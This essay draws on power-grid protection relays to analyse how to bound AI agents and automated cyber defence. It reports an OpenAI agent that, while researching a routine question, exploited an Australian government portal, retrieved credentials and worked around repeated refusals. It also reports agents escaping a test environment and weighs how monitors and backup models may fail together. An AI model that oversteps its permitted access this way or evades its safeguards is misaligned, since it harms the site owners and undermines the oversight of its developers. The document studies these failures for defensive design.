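In June 2026, an agent built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government website while researching a routine question. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

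Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password.

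OpenAI's later review found that its models had also accessed other Australian sites:

| Site | How the models got in | What they obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare statistics portal | Commands sent through the public reporting page | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics; the model also wrote files |
| New South Wales crime statistics | Credentials that the public crime map gives to every browser | Configuration, job logs and website metadata |
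| Victorian Department of Health | An access key left exposed | Reporting configuration and aggregate survey statistics |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Third-party browsing and download services; attempts to bypass access controls failed | Statistics that appear to have been public |

OpenAI found no evidence that the models had accessed anyone's medical records.

The agent's permission was narrow. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) accepts that the models had no authority to access the sites as they did. This shows what the company intended, but it doesn't establish that anyone had told the model, and the limit was at most an instruction. The agent had live internet access, and nothing on OpenAI's side confined it to published data. This is like wiring a relay to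 every breaker in a substation and relying on its settings to make it open only one.

The missing boundary was probably an enforced limit on the agent's internet access, since OpenAI afterwards added network restrictions and controls to block live access. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough. The Medicare portal was a sensible place to look for the answer, so it would have been on the list, and the commands went through the page that ordinary visitors use. A stored copy of published statistics would have been much safer, but a model that trains only on stored copies gets no practice searching the live web.

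The government's side also lacked a boundary, though where it was missing is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the portal's code and found that it directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The files the agent wrote might have been charts that the portal generated for anyone who requested one. On this reading, the agent may have been following the website's instructions.

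OpenAI's fuller statement, which came three days later, makes the innocent explanation harder to accept. An open guest entrance could explain the access, but it would not by itself explain a model running commands and retrieving credentials. But outsiders are relying on OpenAI's account, which has changed. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while its statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. When Martin wrote, neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs, which are much like the relay recording a protection engineer would normally start with when investigating a trip.

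Enforced limits can fail too. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI paused training for the second time in September, after agents escaped from a test environment the company had already strengthened.

### Checking a boundary when nothing is conserved

A differential relay can check its whole zone by measuring current at the edges, because current is conserved. Most of what an AI agent does involves no conserved quantity, so it can't be checked this way.

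Money is the best exception. Suppose the refund agent's payment account starts the day with $5,000, ends it with $4,300 and receives no deposits. If the gateway has recorded $650 in refunds, another $50 must have left by some other route. The shop can detect this without understanding the agent's reasoning, but it can't tell whether the $650 went to the right customers.

Data volume works less well because copying a file leaves the original in place. A gateway can count the bytes that leave, but the count is a poor measure of their importance. A 40-character password is about 40 bytes, so a limit of one megabyte a day would let out 25,000 such passwords. The Medicare agent was looking for a single figure. A computing budget limits how long an agent can keep working, which is useful against runaway processes, but the breach seems to have taken no more than about an hour.

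One possible substitute is to compare records from both ends, as line relays do. Every request an agent sends should appear in both its developer's log and the log of the site that receives it. A request that appeared only in the site's log would mean that the agent had found a route its developer wasn't monitoring. This check would detect hidden actions, but the problem with the Medicare requests was that they were unauthorised, and they would presumably have appeared in both logs.

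Much of the grid does without an exact check. A distance relay only estimates where a fault is, so engineers allow for its errors by stopping zone 1 short of the far end of the line. An agent's boundary could have a similar margin. If a task needs published health statistics, for example, the gateway could permit file downloads from a government data catalogue and refuse interactive pages, even though some of those pages are harmless. The size of the margin would be hard to choose, because engineers can add up the errors of their transformers and line data, but nobody has comparable figures for how far a language model may stray from its task.

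### Actions that are hard to list

A relay wired to three breakers can leave them in only eight combinations of open and closed, so an engineer can study them all. An AI agent with 20 tools has 20¹⁰ (about ten trillion) possible ten-step sequences of tool calls, even without counting the different inputs it could give each tool, and nobody can review that many in advance.

The obvious answer is to give agents fewer and simpler actions, as the refund gateway does. This suits much commercial work, which repeats the same few operations. A gateway also doesn't need to check every sequence of actions if it can check each step separately, though some harmful plans consist entirely of steps that look harmless.

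An AI agent's action can easily be broader than it looks, because its effects depend on the system that receives it, which the agent's developer may not control or understand. In the Medicare case, the agent sent a request to a public web page, but the server carried out instructions contained in the request, so the agent could do whatever the server could do. A breaker, by contrast, does the same thing whichever relay trips it.

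Simple actions are not always safe. The relays in Spain's grid could only disconnect equipment, yet their disconnections blacked out the country in 2025. Because the relays had such a narrow range of actions, engineers could later simulate the event and work out how each disconnection had raised the voltage. An AI agent with a short list of possible actions would be easier to study in the same way.

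### Looking for another way in

When a request fails, an agent may try something else, whereas a relay does not look for another way to interrupt the current if its trip signal doesn't reach its breaker. Trying alternatives makes agents useful for research, and OpenAI's account suggests that it also caused the breach. The model had difficulty getting the information and took steps that nobody had authorised. Martin reports that Australia's prime minister described an agent that found a way around repeated refusals.

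Gaps in a boundary therefore matter more for an agent than for a relay. A fault falls in a dead zone only by chance, but an agent can keep trying until it finds a gap. If one attempt in a thousand finds a gap and the attempts are independent, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting through. Rare crossings also add up over many runs. OpenAI's security team searched billions of training and evaluation runs for incidents. If only one run in a million crossed a boundary, a billion runs would contain a thousand crossings.

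An agent can do this without malice, even when its task is unrelated to hacking. Martin describes work by Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, that linked attempted attacks on several websites in May and June to agents attributed to OpenAI. The agents used standard attack techniques, such as inserting database commands into a web form, while doing ordinary data retrieval.

But an agent that searches for a way around a boundary also gives warning, unlike a random fault. A gateway can count refused requests and suspend the agent. The Medicare agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency before it turned to the portal. If OpenAI had suspended the run at that point, the breach would not have happened. This reply seems strong because it doesn't depend on working out what the agent is trying to do. However, someone has to set a threshold. Websites refuse requests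 for innocent reasons, such as an expired link, and a gateway that stopped an agent at every refusal would stop nearly all agents. The threshold should be much lower for attempts to bypass a login than for missing pages.

OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company would monitor models more closely during training (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Kwon also called the breaches "not super sophisticated". If he is right, simple monitoring might have caught them, but that may not be true of later models.

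### Shared accounts and willing helpers

An agent can affect systems outside its scope without touching them directly. Norm Hardy described an early example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates code for the computer to run, had permission to write to a protected directory where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to alter that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

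Shared credentials create similar openings. The New South Wales crime map gives the same credentials to every visitor's browser, and the exposed key in Victoria would presumably have worked for anyone who found it. A server that receives such a credential cannot identify who is using it or why. Individual credentials like those South and colleagues propose would help, because each service could check the authority of the person behind the request. They would not have protected the Medicare portal, which required no credential.

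People are harder to bring within a boundary. An agent with no access to the payroll can email an employee who has it and ask for a change. If the employee agrees, they make the change under their authority, and every technical control works as intended. The shop could forbid the agent from emailing staff, but many agents exist to correspond with people. A more practical rule might be to label every message from an agent, so the employee knows to check who wants the change.

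Protection zones contain faults but have never contained all the effects of clearing them, so it would be unfair to expect complete isolation from AI agents. When relays disconnected the plants near Granada, the voltage rose for every other plant in the region. Zones are still useful because most faults are local. We don't yet know whether most errors by AI agents are local too, and it probably depends on how many agents share the same accounts, software and underlying model.

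### Overlaps and dead zones

If zones overlapped for an AI agent, two parties, such as its developer and the owner of the website it is using, could each stop the same action alone. The drawback is similar to that on the grid, since either party could interrupt legitimate work by mistake. For example, a supplier's website might lock out a shop's agent for behaviour that the shop had approved. Mason's argument for accepting overlap, that the alternative is a gap, seems to apply here as well.

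However, people who share a duty may each assume that the other is dealing with it, and neither may act. By contrast, when a fault occurs where two protection zones overlap, both relays trip independently. An overlap between organisations would therefore work only if each had to act on its own evidence, without waiting for the other.

A dead zone would be an action that neither party stops even though each side's controls work as designed. The Medicare breach resembled one in its effects. The portal accepted the agent's requests, and nobody at OpenAI noticed them at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four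 agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company did not tell the New South Wales crime statistics bureau until 18 September, or the Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September.

The comparison is imperfect because a true dead zone exists even when every relay works correctly, whereas the controls on both sides had defects that their owners have since tried to repair. Intertripping, one remedy for dead zones, is still relevant. Between a developer and a website's owner, the equivalent of the trip signal would be a quick warning to someone who can close the security gap. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform others even with partial information, and supported mandatory reporting of breaches.

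The law may also leave a gap in responsibility. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. Criminal offences often depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the access or known of it at the time.

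The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to consider a failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply if a company developed a model that engages in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The offence would assign every such action to at least one party, whatever the agent's instructions said. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also reports plans for a dedicated regulator that could penalise companies that don't notify the government rapidly.

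An offence of this kind would depend on what courts regard as reasonable steps. For relays, decades of standards and investigations have fairly clearly established what counts as reasonable, including how far a zone may extend and how soon an owner must explain a wrong trip. AI agents have no comparable body of practice, but a court could at least ask whether the developer had enforced the limits it relied on or had only written them down.

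## Ordering AI systems and people by who acts first

Even a well-bounded AI agent will sometimes fail to stop a problem it is responsible for. When a relay fails to clear a fault, a backup relay trips after a delay and disconnects more of the grid. AI systems and people could follow the same order. The one with the narrowest authority would act first, and one with wider authority would act only if the problem remained after a set time.

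Cyber defence is a good test case because security software already isolates computers from the network without human approval. Isolating a computer resembles a relay trip because both take one element out of service to protect the rest, and both can disconnect a healthy element by mistake.

### Security software that acts without approval

Microsoft Defender, a security product for organisations, has a function called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft says the function combines signals from devices, email and user accounts into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts an attacker controls, and restricts them. It can suspend an account or block traffic to and from a suspicious device. In May 2026 Microsoft announced a preview of full isolation, which temporarily cuts off most of a device's traffic but keeps its link to the security team's tools.

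Microsoft (2024) reported an average of three minutes to stop a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment. That is about 3,000 times as long as a relay and breaker take to clear a fault. It may still be too slow for the fastest attacks, which Microsoft says can now encrypt thousands of devices in less than five minutes.

Microsoft says the detectors behind these actions have a precision of 99 percent or higher. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* points out that this is a threshold for the detectors' output, not a false-alarm rate for the whole system. Microsoft has reported disrupting 35,000 ransomware incidents a month, so even a 1 percent error rate would mean 350 mistakes a month across its customers.

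These detectors are mostly narrow, purpose-built models. General language models have so far been slower and less accurate at this kind of work. Security Point Break (2026) reports on 120 days of use of another Microsoft product, an agent that uses a language model to investigate incidents and raise new alerts. The agent took a median of 28 minutes per incident, and 80.1 percent of 1,088 graded alerts were correct. If each of those alerts had isolated a machine, about 217 isolations would have been mistakes. An agent like this should come late in the order, where it can gather evidence for a person.

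CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that customers can set the level of automation for each group of devices and exempt particular users or machines, though Microsoft advises against switching the function off. A sensible policy would weigh how much harm a mistaken action could do and how quickly someone could undo it. For example, a security team might let the software isolate up to five office computers in one incident but require a manager's approval for a sixth or for any server.

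### An attack that needed a wider response

Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution in which Defender acted narrowly first and more widely later. The attacker already controlled an administrator's account. On the second day, Defender restricted five compromised accounts, which blocked thousands of attempts to reach other machines.

The attacker still had other privileged accounts. On the fifth day, the attacker tried to switch off machines' protection through Group Policy, a Windows mechanism that sends settings to many machines at once. Defender restricted more than a dozen further accounts and devices and temporarily blocked new policies on 700 devices. About ten minutes later, the attacker tried to distribute ransomware through Group Policy, but this encrypted no machines. Defender protected roughly 97 percent of the devices that the attacker tried to encrypt.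 The attacker reached the rest over ordinary file-sharing connections.

This is graded escalation without a timer. The wider response came three days after the first, when the attacker did something new. A fixed delay would not have helped in between, because the attack seemed to be under control. The case supports widening a response when new evidence arrives, but it is one success described by the company that sells the product, so it doesn't show how often a wider response is a mistake.

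### A design with a 15-second margin

A timer is more useful when the first action fails outright. Suppose a company divides its site into network segments of 40 machines each. An agent on each machine may isolate only that machine, a segment controller may cut off its segment, and only a person may disconnect the whole site.

The segment controller has to wait long enough for the local agent to succeed, just as an upstream relay waits for the one downstream. The margin between them might be:

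| Part of the margin | Time |
|---|---|
| Isolation takes effect | 3 s |
| Confirmation arrives | 5 s |
| Timing error | 2 s |
| Safety margin | 5 s |
| Total | 15 s |

These figures are invented for the example. An attack on one laptop would then go as follows:

1. At 0 seconds, the laptop's agent detects that a program is rapidly encrypting files and orders isolation. The segment controller detects the unusual traffic itself and starts a 15-second timer. The person on duty gets an alert.
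2. By 3 seconds, the laptop should be off the network.
3. By 8 seconds, the network switch should have confirmed that the laptop has stopped sending traffic. The timer resets, and the other 39 machines keep working.
4. If the laptop is still sending traffic at 15 seconds, the controller cuts off the segment.
5. If the attack is still active at 30 seconds, the person decides whether to disconnect the site.

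The confirmation comes from the switch because a compromised laptop could send a false one. Breaker-failure logic relies on current instead of the breaker's position contacts for a similar reason. The controller also needs its own way to detect the attack. If it relied on a message from the local agent to start the timer, the timer would never start when the agent missed the attack.

Whether a 15-second wait is too long depends on the attack. If ransomware encrypted 3,000 devices in five minutes at a steady pace, it would reach 150 of them during the first wait and a total of 300 by the person's turn to act. At the educational institution, where the attacker's last two steps were ten minutes apart, a 15-second wait would have made almost no difference.

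Protection engineers can calculate how long a grid will withstand a given fault, then choose a margin to fit. There is no such calculation for an attack, because the attacker chooses the pace. An attacker who knew the delay could pause until the timer reset, then resume from another machine. The controller would therefore have to count suspicious events over hours or days as well as time each one.

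### When confirmation is missing or the diagnosis is wrong

Suppose the local agent isolates the laptop correctly, but the switch's confirmation gets lost. If the controller assumes the isolation failed, it cuts off a segment of 40 machines instead of one laptop. Assuming success avoids that, but may let an attack continue when an isolation really has failed. Pilot schemes on transmission lines involve the same choice. If the site isolates 50 machines a month and loses one confirmation in a hundred, a controller that assumes failure would disconnect a healthy segment about once every two months.

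The retrip, a second attempt to open a stuck breaker, suggests a way to reduce this risk. When the local agent orders isolation, the controller could also tell the switch to close the laptop's network port. Either method would be enough to isolate the laptop, and neither would affect other machines. Defender does something similar with suspicious devices it doesn't manage. Microsoft says the machines Defender does manage block traffic from those devices' network addresses.

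A wrong diagnosis is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent detects rapid encryption in a shared folder and isolates its laptop, but the cause is a legitimate backup program on a server in the same segment. Isolating the laptop doesn't stop the encryption, so after 15 seconds the controller cuts off the segment, turning a small mistake into a large one.

Breaker-failure logic mostly avoids this problem by checking the current through the breaker that should have opened. The segment controller could likewise check whether the laptop is still communicating. If it is, isolation has failed and a wider response makes sense. If the laptop has stopped communicating but the encryption continues, either the diagnosis was wrong or the attack has already spread. The controller can't easily tell which, so it would do better to look for the machine now causing the encryption than to disconnect all 40.

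Microsoft says a security team can undo every automatic action. This limits the harm from a mistake but doesn't remove it. An office worker can probably wait ten minutes for a laptop to reconnect, but a hospital may not be able to wait that long for patient records.

### Backups that make the same mistake

The design so far assumes that the segment controller will detect an attack that the local agent misses. If they use the same language model and the same evidence, both may well miss it. An attacker who found text that fooled one copy could use it on the other.

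Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers are wrong together. Applied to missed attacks, it is:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally accurate checkers always fail together. Suppose the local agent misses 10 percent of attacks. The correlations in the second and third rows come from the paper's tests of 15 models on true and false statements.

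| Backup | Misses on its own | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model, in the worst case | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Another model from the same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| A model from a different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| A simple rule with independent errors | 20% | 0 | 2% |

Using a different company's model does fairly little to reduce shared failures. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two models from the same family both accepted the same false statement 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for models from different families. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the rate was slightly higher across families than within them.

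Other studies disagree about how much choosing models from different companies reduces the similarity of their errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found almost no such difference among leading models, at 0.40 within Google's Gemini family and 0.42 between companies. Errors may also become more similar as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance.

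Adding more models doesn't help much either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. None of these experiments involved cyberattacks, so the exact figures may not carry over, but it would be unwise to assume that security models are more independent.

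The last row of the table suggests a better backup. A rule in the network switch could cut off any laptop that contacts more than 50 other machines in a minute. It would miss slow attacks and sometimes stop legitimate software, but a hidden instruction in an email could not prevent it from acting. Adding the rule can improve the pair even if it performs worse than the model when each works alone. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents for managing investments, also recommends combining different models with conventional programs.

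A backup model that works by reading the first model's reasoning has a further weakness, because AI systems' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Correct actions that add up to an outage

Delays set the order in which levels act, but they don't coordinate agents at the same level. Suppose an online service has 100 servers and needs at least 60 to carry its load. A faulty software update makes every server behave as if an attacker had taken it over. Each local agent isolates its own server, as it should given the evidence it has, and the service goes down. The segment controller never acts, because every isolation succeeded.

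Conventional automation has already failed in a similar way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business in October 2025. Three independent copies of a program kept the network addresses of a major database service up to date. One copy, which was running late, checked that its list of addresses was newer than the one in use, but by the time it wrote the list, a newer one had replaced the one it checked against. Another copy then deleted the late copy's list because it was old, which removed every address for the service. AWS had three copies so that the failure of one would not matter, but all three had the same flaw.

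Later that day, automatic checks repeatedly failed on healthy equipment, so the system took some of it out of service. For some customers, the remaining equipment couldn't carry the load. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove this way.

The 100-server service could have a similar limit. After 20 isolations in ten minutes, any more would need approval from the segment controller or a person. The faulty update would then leave 80 servers running, which is more than enough. In a real attack on 30 servers, however, ten compromised servers would stay connected while approval was pending. The operator has to choose between these errors, much as a protection engineer chooses between security and dependability.

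An attacker could also provoke the defence into causing the outage. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, calls for safeguards against this. In a test network with 18 accounts, a simulated attack led Microsoft Defender to disable all of them, including the administrator's, so nobody could log in to undo it. A larger organisation would probably have had some accounts left, but losing the administrator's would still have slowed its recovery.

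One remedy is an emergency account that the automatic defence can't disable. An attacker who gained access to it would be very hard to stop, so the organisation would have to keep the password offline and raise an alarm whenever anyone used the account.

### What to leave to a person

In the 15-second design, the person makes the largest decision but has only 30 seconds from the initial alert to read the evidence. That is hardly enough time to decide whether to disconnect a site where hundreds of people work. In the AWS outage, engineers needed 50 minutes to identify the missing addresses as the problem. Later, they switched off automatic capacity removal 2 hours and 44 minutes after their monitoring had detected the trouble.

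The person may also misunderstand what the automatic systems have done. Enriquez describes an incident in spring 2025 in which a user entered a password on a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several machines. The organisation's analysts didn't know that these restrictions were automatic, so they mistook them for signs of a spreading attack and called in senior managers. Defender labels incidents in which it has acted, but an analyst has to look for the label and know what it means.

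It still makes sense to keep a person in the order, because people seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human range compares people with each other, so it doesn't establish how often a person and a model would make the same mistake. A person who sees only the AI system's summary is also less independent of the system than they appear, just as two relays are less independent of each other if they share a current transformer.

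Mason's division between relays and operators seems right for AI systems and people too. When trouble develops slowly, as it did over five days at the educational institution, a person should decide what to do. In fast attacks, people can do more by setting the AI system's limits beforehand and reversing its mistakes afterwards.

If an attack is still spreading at 30 seconds and the person hasn't answered, doing nothing lets it continue, while disconnecting the site automatically gives a machine the widest authority of all. A compromise is a default action that is easy to undo. The system could block administrative changes across the site for ten minutes, as Defender did with Group Policy, and leave everyone's ordinary work alone. The block would expire unless a person renewed it. It could therefore expire while the attacker is still there, like a breaker that recloses onto a fault.

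### More scrutiny for wider authority

North American rules let a company choose its own relay settings after consulting its neighbours, but require outside review of schemes that act across the system. A similar distinction would suit this design. The security team could adjust the local agents by itself, but for the segment controller it should need agreement from the people whose services depend on the segment, and evidence that one mistaken disconnection would not bring down anything essential. Someone should also check how the controller interacts with other automatic systems, since cutting off a segment might cause a load balancer to move its traffic to servers that can't handle it.

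Rehearsals would provide much of this evidence. Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before wide release, which can show whether they identify attacks correctly. But a company also needs to know what stops working when a segment goes offline, and the surest way to learn that is to disconnect one on a quiet day. The exercise would also replace the invented figures of 3 and 5 seconds with measured ones. AWS had no established procedure for restoring one of the systems that failed in October 2025, and is now building tests of that recovery.

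An agent's authority could also change with its record. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes three degrees of oversight: the agent acts alone, prepares an action for a person to confirm, or waits for a person's authorisation. A single failed check would immediately raise the oversight by one level, and it would fall again only after a sustained run of good results. Zagarella reasons that a missed danger usually does far more harm than some temporary extra checking.

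In cyber defence, however, extra checking can do harm by slowing the response to an attack. If an agent is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 actions is about 63 percent, so a busy agent would often lose its freedom to act. An attacker could also deliberately cause a false alarm, then attack while the agent was waiting for approval. The rule would work better for the segment controller, which acts rarely and can do more damage. After a one-off mistake, the local agent could keep its authority to isolate one machine, provided that someone can quickly reconnect the machine.
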